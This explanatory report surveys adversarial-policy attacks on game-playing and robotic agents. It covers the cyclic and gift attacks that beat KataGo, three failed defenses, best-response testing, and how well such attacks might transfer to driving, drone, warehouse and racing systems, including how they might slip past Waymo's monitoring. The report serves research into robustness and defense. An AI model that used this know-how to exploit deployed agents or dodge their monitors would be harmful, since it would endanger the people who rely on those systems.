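KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains the error in a Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones is safe if it has two "eyes", enclosed points that the opponent can't fill. An eye is usually false, and offers no protection, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule of thumb fails for groups that loop back on themselves, which two apparently false eyes can keep alive. People usually grasp the exception after a few examples, but the network seems to need a great many, and self-play rarely produces them. According to a post in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, a simple counting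 method that ignores loops works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better one.

KataGo's confidence would also have been a problem for an attacker that used a substitute for the reward. The antagonistic value agent would have received almost no reward while setting up the ring, because KataGo's estimate of its own position barely moved. The agent's first clear signal would have come once the ring was lost. That is still earlier than the final result, because in games the attacker won, KataGo's predictions became about as accurate as in ordinary games roughly 40 to 50 moves before the end.

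It is unknown whether victim entropy would have worked better. KataGo's move choices could have had high or low entropy even when it estimated a high chance of winning. Counting moves, as the main 2021 attacker did, would not work in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible states. The attacker would see almost every position after the opening only once.

### Other Go programs have the same flaw

Without further training, the KataGo attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make, so it repeatedly mispredicted the opponent's moves.

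A Go expert on the research team did much better than the automated attacker after studying records of its games and learning to carry out the attack without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat Leela Zero running at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The automated attacker's low win rates therefore came from how it carried out the attack, and the other programs were not much safer than KataGo.

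Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could practice on an open-source program and then attack a closed one. If attackers can't see the victim's reward, this might be a better option than watching its moves. They would need a similar agent to practice on, but could train on wins and losses as usual.

### Three defenses that failed

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to protect a Go program. They trained new attackers against each defended program, because a defense that stops only old attacks is of limited use.

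KataGo's developers introduced the first defense in December 2022, when they began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found new examples. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits per move. After more training, however, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked later networks, and one cyclic attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training data, but another cyclic attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

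The "gift attack" exploits another weakness, unrelated to rings. KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but won less often against deeper search.

The second defense had nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and the researchers then trained the attacker against the improved victim. The victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against each attacker it trained against, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But the last attacker, trained after the victim's final round, won 42% of games even when the victim used 65,536 visits. Its total training took 26% as much computation as the victim's.

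For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined information mainly from neighboring points. Such a network might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on a large ring. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, but it had the same weakness. Even the original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

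| Defense | Best new attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The table doesn't show which defense is best, because the victims differed in strength and the attackers in training. All three defenses increased the resources needed for an attack, but each program still lost to a new version of the cyclic attack, and a human expert could carry out several of these attacks by hand.

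Tseng and colleagues suspect the underlying problem is self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots. They still think training on enough attacks might work, since learning to stop any one fixed attack took little computation. The difficulty was finding new attacks to train on, which took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo is still improving. Its official training page announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, and the training run has produced more than 93 million games. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has also released transformer-based networks, which play more strongly and misread fewer complicated fights. Neither page gives results against cyclic attackers. The vision transformer experiment is a reason not to assume that the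 new design removes the weakness, though that program was much weaker than KataGo's current networks.

In his undated interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, thanks to examples added by hand, but he calls the general problem "still unsolved". Rings can differ in size, in the eyes they contain and in the groups fighting around them, which makes too many combinations for examples to cover. Someone would have to train a new attacker against the current networks to find out how hard they are to beat.

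### Testing with a trained opponent

The Go studies are examples of best-response testing. The tester freezes an agent and trains an opponent for the sole purpose of beating it. The quantity of interest is the agent's exploitability:

exploitability = best response's average score − its average score if both sides played perfectly

Nobody can compute a best response in a game as large as Go, so the trained attacker's score gives only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If perfect players would each win half the games, an attacker that wins 72% shows that the victim's exploitability is at least 22 percentage points. A failed attack is very weak evidence that the victim is robust, because a better attacker may exist.

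Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker against the final victim of the nine-round defense. It won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The last attacker in the series still won 42% of games when the same victim used sixteen times as many visits as that. Someone who had tested only the separate attacker might have concluded that the victim was nearly safe with enough search.

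Best-response testing can also reveal differences that don't show up in ordinary matches. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) studies *Legends of Code and Magic*, a card game designed for AI competitions, in which players can't see each other's hands. The champion program, ByteRL, chooses its moves with a neural network, without search. Rubin's agent guesses the hidden cards many times, considers possible plans for its turn against each guess, and picks the plan with the best average result. One version won 50.5% of games against ByteRL, so the two seemed about equally strong. Rubin then trained an attacker against ByteRL and against two versions of the searching agent.

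| Victim | Attacker's final win rate | Attacker's highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search with 16 guesses | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search with 64 guesses | 69.3% | 74.5% |

The gap between ByteRL and the version with 16 guesses is 28 percentage points. However, the version that was evenly matched with ByteRL used 64 guesses and did not know which cards were in the opponent's deck, while both versions in the attack test did. Knowing the cards raised the searching agent's win rate against ByteRL to 59.6% in ordinary matches. The agents under attack were therefore probably less evenly matched than the 50.5% suggests, although a difference of about ten points in ordinary play would not obviously explain a gap of 28.

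Rubin trained only one attacker per victim, so chance may explain why the agent with more guesses did worse. He also did not attack the strictest version of his agent, which had beaten ByteRL under the competition's time limit. Still, as in the Go experiments, search made victims harder to exploit without making them safe.

### The defenses proposed in 2021

Fujimoto and colleagues suggested three defenses against attackers like theirs: testing agents with such attackers, letting victims keep learning, and switching between policies.

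Testing is the easiest to recommend, but developers have access to their own agent's reward, value function and network weights, so they have no reason to test it only with a reward-free attacker. A reward-free test is mainly useful for estimating what an outsider could do. Even then, a good result can be misleading, because an attacker that counts moves gets no signal from a greedy victim, however weak that victim is.

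A victim that keeps learning is harder to attack because the attacker's information goes out of date. KataGo is the closest real example. New training data stopped old attackers, but new attackers then got through. KataGo also knows the result of every training game, an advantage that many deployed agents lack. An agent without a reliable reward after deployment may have nothing to learn from. If it does keep learning, it becomes exposed to attacks on training, such as reward poisoning. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a victim while attackers are still looking for an exploit, but they did not test this.

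Switching between policies helps only if the policies have different weaknesses, and versions of the same agent often share the same ones. The last attacker in the nine-round series could beat every earlier version of the victim, even when the victim used a lot of search. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the latest KataGo network also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, though not against a much earlier one.

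Independently trained programs should offer more protection, at least at first. If a defender tossed a coin before each game to choose between KataGo and Leela Zero, an automated attacker that won 97.3% of games against KataGo and 6.1% against Leela Zero would win about 52% overall. But the attacker could then train against both. If the opening moves revealed which program it was facing, it could use a different attack for each, and the coin toss would no longer help. The human expert beat both programs with the same basic method.

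Another possible defense is policy obfuscation, hiding or blurring a policy so that observers learn less about it. A developer could withhold action probabilities and limit how often outsiders may query the agent. This would have made the automated Go attack much harder, because the attacker relied on KataGo's network to predict its replies. It would not have stopped the expert, who learned the attack from game records, or an attacker who practiced on a similar program.

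The developer could also make the agent act more randomly. Against the 2021 attacker, this might backfire by giving it some entropy to measure.

### What randomness costs

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, analyze maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximize

expected reward + entropy of its actions

In their example, an agent chooses between two actions, worth 2 and 1. An ordinary agent always takes the better action. A maximum-entropy agent takes it with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73. The table shows the consequences for both agents.

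| Agent | Expected reward | Expected reward plus entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better action | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Maximizes reward plus entropy | 1.73 | 2.31 |

Eysenbach and Levine prove that the last column is also the agent's worst-case reward if an adversary can choose the reward function from a certain set. By that measure, the random agent is the more robust of the two, but it gives up 0.27 of its ordinary reward.

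This adversary replaces the reward r(a) for each action with r(a) − ln q(a), where q is any probability distribution over the actions. Since −ln q(a) is never negative, the adversary can only choose how to divide a bonus among the actions. It cannot change which states the agent meets, which is all that an adversarial policy can do. The theorem therefore does not imply that a more random victim would resist an adversarial policy.

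Randomizing helps in rock-paper-scissors, but a perfect player of Breakthrough or Go doesn't need to do it, because players take turns and see the whole board. An imperfect player might still benefit, because varied replies could disrupt an attacker's long-term plan. But random moves would not correct KataGo's misjudgment of rings, and some of them would be mistakes.

Training an agent to withstand an adversary can also have drawbacks. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained four simulated robots while an adversary altered their observations, and compared them with robots trained normally.

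| Robot | Loss of ordinary return | Worst return under attack, normal training | Worst return under attack, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 32% | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker | 56% | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 72% | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 68% | −3,107 | 1,648 |

The robust robots did far better under attack but earned between a third and almost three-quarters less return when not attacked. According to the paper, this happens because a strong adversary makes training get stuck on safe but mediocre policies. In theory, many tasks have a policy that is both optimal and robust, and adjusting the adversary's strength during training recovered some of the lost performance. IMAP's attacks on robots trained with WocaR showed that robust training does not guarantee safety.

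These adversaries changed what the robots observed, so the exact performance losses may not apply to defenses against an opponent's moves. KataGo's developers used only a small amount of adversarial training because they wanted to preserve the program's strength in normal games.

### Training teams to expect faults

MARTA, a method Mguni and colleagues first published in August 2025, trains the rest of a cooperative team to cope when a member malfunctions. It adds two learning agents to the team's training. One, the Switcher, decides which member malfunctions and when. The other controls that member, making it act either at random or as harmfully as possible. The Switcher receives a fixed penalty for each malfunction, so it learns to save them for when they would do the most damage. In a traffic task, it concentrated them at intersections and at points where vehicles enter or leave.

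The table shows how much MARTA raised the final return of teams with faulty members, compared with the same learning algorithm on its own.

| Task | Gain in return |
|---|---|
| Traffic junction | 11.1% |
| Pursuit in the particle environment | 21.4% |
| Foraging | 44.6% |
| StarCraft II, three Marines | 114.9% |
| StarCraft II, eight Marines | 9.3% |

The large difference between the two StarCraft tasks fits the idea that losing one member matters more in a small team. The results average only three training runs. In the pursuit task, choosing when to cause malfunctions worked much better than causing them at random times. In the same task, MARTA also improved teams trained with MADDPG, the algorithm that Fujimoto and colleagues used for their cooperative teams.

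Mguni and colleagues designed MARTA for faults such as stuck actuators and failed controllers, which they distinguish from teammates who deliberately mislead the others. The worst-case faults give the team some practice against hostile behavior. But researchers broke each of the defended Go programs by training a new attacker against the finished program, and MARTA's main tests did not include this kind of attack.

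## How far do the results carry over to deployed systems?

The attackers that beat the Breakthrough victim learned the weaknesses of one neural network, so they would probably be useless against a different agent. Even in Go, where several programs share a weakness, the automated attacker rarely beat programs it had not trained against. Someone could apply the 2021 method to a new victim, but it depends on conditions that most deployed systems don't meet. The lesson that carries over best is that an agent can perform very well on average and still fail badly against an opponent trained to beat it.

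### Which deployed systems use learned policies?

The 2021 attack can be applied to any victim that chooses actions, regardless of how its policy was produced. But most of the evidence on adversarial policies comes from agents trained by reinforcement learning, so it applies best to systems trained the same way.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such system, driving software trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, where a second model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. GT Sophy is another. This racing agent learned to race by reinforcement learning and became a permanent part of the PlayStation game Gran Turismo 7 in November 2023, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026).

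The evidence is weaker for drones and warehouse robots. The delivery company Zipline uses machine learning to train its drones' obstacle avoidance, but this may not be reinforcement learning. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that Amazon is using a set of models called DeepFleet to coordinate more than a million warehouse robots. According to *DEEPFLEET* (2025), these models learned from records of the robots' movements. In Logistics Matters' *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, Amazon describes predicting the robots' locations as a way to teach a model to understand traffic. DeepFleet therefore started as a model of traffic rather than an agent pursuing a reward.

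The table shows how well the assumptions of the 2021 board-game tests fit these four systems. The entries are rough judgments about an attacker from outside the company.

| Assumption | Driving software | Delivery drones | Warehouse robots | Racing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim stays frozen | Between updates | Between updates | Unclear | Between updates |
| The attacker can practice very often | No | No | Only an insider | Yes |
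| The attacker sees the full state | No | No | Only an insider | Nearly |
| The same states recur | No | No | Rarely | No |
| The attacker sees the victim's actions | Mostly | Mostly | Only an insider | Mostly |
| Nobody watches for odd behavior | No | No | Unclear | Probably |

### Does the victim stay frozen?

Waymo describes its driving software as "not static". Its Critic flags poor driving on the road, engineers use these cases to produce better training examples, and the company tests each new version before releasing it. The Robot Report writes that DeepFleet will also learn over time.

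A system that changes with each release may still stay the same between releases. Between July 2024 and July 2025, eight updates to Gran Turismo 7, one to three months apart, added tracks for GT Sophy. An attacker that could train in a few weeks would have time to use what it learned before the next update, and adding a track doesn't necessarily change how the agent drives on the old ones.

### How long would it take to watch a million actions?

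The main 2021 attacker counted a million victim actions. The table shows how long that would take in different settings, using example game and encounter lengths.

| What the attacker watches | Time for a million actions |
|---|---|
| Ten decisions per second, around the clock | 28 hours |
| One decision per second, around the clock | 11.6 days |
| One decision per second, eight hours a day | 35 days |
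| Online board games with 20 victim moves, ten minutes each | 347 days |
| One 20-second encounter with a self-driving car every half hour, one decision per second | 2.9 years |

The last row is the most realistic for driving, because following a car is not enough to learn how it responds to an attacker. The 2021 attacker had to take part in the game to find out how the victim responded, and it lost more than 99% of the games it recorded. Losing 50,000 board games does no harm, but thousands of failed attempts to disrupt a car would be dangerous and hard to hide.

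Several attackers could share their observations if the cars all ran the same software, but they would still have far less data than the developer. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. If they drove two million miles a week at an average of 25 miles per hour, and each car made one decision per second, the fleet would make a million decisions about every 35 minutes.

GT Sophy is much easier to practice against, because a player can race it at home, see who won and start again. But an attacker who can see who won has little reason to use a reward-free method.

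### What can an outsider see?

Other drivers can see a car's position and speed, but not its destination or which objects its cameras, lidar and radar have detected. This hidden information can make the car's choices seem more random than they are.

An agent can perform well with only a partial view. The original GT Sophy received exact track geometry and its opponents' positions, speeds and accelerations. Sony AI later trained a version that used only motion sensors and camera views from its own car. In tests on three tracks, it consistently finished first against 19 opponents, even when it started at the back. The attackers in *SUB-PLAY* also coped with a partial view. But all of these agents learned from rewards, which a reward-free attacker would not have.

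Actions are easier to observe than the full state, since a car's steering and braking show in how it moves. However, an outsider sees the whole system's behavior, which may differ from what the learned policy proposed. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that even the most restricted earlier attacks on teams, apart from those that only add noise, needed records of both observations and actions. Someone watching from the roadside could record only the actions at best.

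The assumption that states recur fits worst. Positions and speeds vary continuously, as in cooperative navigation, so counting actions separately for each state would not work. An attacker could group similar situations, but might still have too few observations of each group to measure entropy. For example, describing each situation with six numbers, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and dividing each number into ten ranges gives a million possible states, or one observation per state on average.

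Wider ranges would provide more observations per state but make predictable behavior look uncertain. A car that brakes exactly when the gap ahead is below 20 meters is perfectly predictable. But an attacker that treated all gaps from 15 to 25 meters as one state might see the car brake half the time and give it the maximum uncertainty score for two actions, 0.69 nats. Predicting actions with a neural network, as adversarial minority influence does, would be more practical than counting them.

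### Who would notice?

In the 2021 tests, nobody reacted to the attacker's behavior. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes two kinds of monitoring that would make an attack harder. A validation layer in the car checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if the path risks a collision. A second system, the Critic, checks driving on the road and in simulation afterwards for undesirable behavior.

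These checks should work better against crashes than against delay. If attackers boxed a car in and it waited, it might obey every rule and still fail to reach its destination. The Critic could flag the delay, but only after the attack had succeeded. Neither of Waymo's articles reports a test against an opponent trained to disrupt its cars. The company's simulated traffic already reacts to what the car does, so it would be a natural place to run such a test.

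Zipline's drones have different protections. In Sequoia Capital's *Inside Zipline's Autonomous System*, Zipline's leaders say each aircraft has two flight computers and a third, smaller one that monitors their health and selects which of them controls the aircraft. One person oversees 100 aircraft. The backup computer protects against faults such as a bad connector, but it might not help if a healthy computer made a poor decision, because a second computer running the same software would probably make the same decision.

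### An attack on physical robots

Li and colleagues tested their attack, adversarial minority influence, on a swarm of ten e-puck2 robots. They believe this was the first real-world evaluation of an adversarial policy. The robots started at random places in an indoor arena and had to gather, a task called rendezvous. One robot was the attacker and was rewarded for greater distances between all the robots. They compared their method with four other attacks and ran each one ten times on the physical robots.

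The attacker's reward was on average 5.43 higher with adversarial minority influence than with the best of the other methods, and the advantage over each of them was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Photographs of the final positions show how many robots failed to gather, which the reward figure doesn't. With the other attacks, the attacker moved away and the remaining robots gathered as usual, but with adversarial minority influence, one victim joined the attacker instead of the group.

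Ten robots form 45 pairs. If only the attacker stays away, nine pairs are separated. If it takes one victim with it, each of the two is far from the other eight, so 16 pairs are separated. The attack could therefore raise the attacker's reward considerably while eight of the nine victims still met. The damage was modest, but the 2021 team experiment could not show any damage beyond the loss of a teammate, and this one did.

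The attacker trained only in simulation, with access to the full state and its reward. Li and colleagues then froze its policy and ran it on one of the physical robots. Training this way would spare an attacker the years of real encounters that counting actions might require. But the simulated victims have to behave like the real ones. Li and colleagues let the attacker practice against the victims' own policies. Someone attacking a company's cars would need a copy of the driving software or a good imitation of it.

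### Physical tests in 2026

Researchers attacked several physical robots in 2026, mostly by altering what the robots saw. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) reports 620 physical trials on two surgical subtasks. The attacks changed the visual input, in some cases by imitating natural variations in the image, and reduced the success rate by an average of 61%. People watching took seconds to notice an attack, which suggests that human supervision may be too slow for some tasks. Training the policies against attacks helped only partly and considerably lowered their success rate without an attack.

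The attacker in *Beyond the Patch* (2026) does not need access to the robot's cameras. The researchers designed patterns for cubes and cylinders in simulation, then made the objects and placed them where a physical robot could see them. The objects still misled the robot, though slightly less well than in simulation because of differences in lighting, shadows and print quality. This attack is closer to an adversarial policy, since anyone who can enter a room can leave an object there. But unlike a trained opponent, a patterned object can't respond to what the robot does.

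The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists several attacks as adversarial policies, most of them tested only in simulators. One, RedVLA, ran on a real robot. The survey uses the term broadly enough to include SA-RL, which alters a robot's observations. No physical test from 2026 appears to have pitted a trained agent against a victim the way the swarm experiment did.

All these attacks were experiments by researchers, and none used a trained attacker against a system in service. The nearest case is the Go expert's win over a KataGo bot on a public server, but the expert was also part of a research team.

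### Does good performance predict robustness?

The most extensive evidence comes from Li and colleagues' October 2025 study of cooperative teams. Its 18 tasks are simulations based on real robots or real data.

The study compared 34 training configurations, each with five random seeds, in 27 settings. One setting had no disturbance. In 13 settings, the team had to perform during a disturbance, and in the other 13 it had to recover after the disturbance had stopped. Across all tasks, this came to 82,620 experiments.

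Six of the 13 disturbances affected actions and six affected observations. Both groups included random, worst-case and learned disturbances, each applied either weakly to every agent or more strongly to one. The remaining disturbance varied properties of the environment, such as mass, and its result was the worst of 50 runs.

Teams that performed well without disturbances also tended to withstand mild ones, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances did more damage. So good average performance is some evidence that a team will cope with small problems, but much weaker evidence that it will cope with severe ones.

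Robustness to one kind of disturbance also did not reliably predict robustness to another. Results for two disturbances were less closely related if one affected observations and the other affected actions or the environment. The paper calls the different kinds "uncorrelated", but its statistical test shows only that the correlations between them were lower, not that they were zero.

The statistics may also make the findings look more certain than they are. Thirteen disturbances form 78 distinct pairs, but the reported test implies 156 correlations, so the study seems to have counted every pair twice. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistic, but the difference between observations, actions and the environment would still be significant. The study also found that robustness to disturbances of a single agent did not predict robustness to disturbances of the whole team.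 That test implies 144 correlations (12 × 12), which would include each disturbance's perfect correlation with itself. This second difference would no longer be significant if each pair were counted once.

Choosing the best training settings for each task raised robustness by an average of 35% and performance without disturbances by 53%, so improving one need not reduce the other. Li and colleagues appear to have chosen the settings using results from these same tests, so the improvement against a new attack could be smaller.

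Matches against people are also a limited test of an agent's worst-case performance. In July 2021, GT Sophy finished first in two of its three races against leading human drivers, but the third exposed serious weaknesses in racing among several cars at high speed. Gizmodo reports that Sony AI's table-tennis robot, Ace, lost both of its matches against professionals in April 2025. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace won matches against seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026. Those players had spent their careers learning to beat other people, and an opponent that had played thousands of games against Ace alone might find weaknesses that they did not.

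### Testing a policy before release

Developers can search for such weaknesses themselves. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, present an open-source tool for testing trained agents in simulation. It wraps around the simulator and lets a tester change the environment, or what an agent observes, before and after each step. It supports three main kinds of test:

- **Search-based testing** looks for situations in which the agent fails. A well-trained spacecraft agent landed safely after most initial pushes but was especially unsafe when pushed downwards and to the right.
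- **Metamorphic testing** checks whether the agent behaves sensibly when the task changes in a known way. An agent that balanced a pole on a cart failed in more than 100 situations that were easier versions of ones it had handled.
- **Adversarial testing** alters the agent's observations to make it choose badly.

The tool can also test games with several players. Gross and colleagues trained two agents to play Connect Four, then varied the column in which the first player placed its opening piece. The second player always won after an opening in column 0, 3, 4 or 6 (numbered from 0 to 6) and lost after one in column 1, 2 or 5. With perfect play, the second player can force a win after an opening in column 1 or 5, so it made mistakes in at least two of those losses. An attacker would need to know only which column to start in.

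By default, Gimitest treats an adversary as something that alters observations, so a developer who wants to test an agent against a trained opponent has to supply that opponent. Gross and colleagues have not yet studied the tool with external simulators such as CARLA, which researchers use for autonomous driving. Gimitest also can't run tests in parallel, which would seriously slow the training of an attacker for 20 million steps, as Gleave and colleagues did in 2019.
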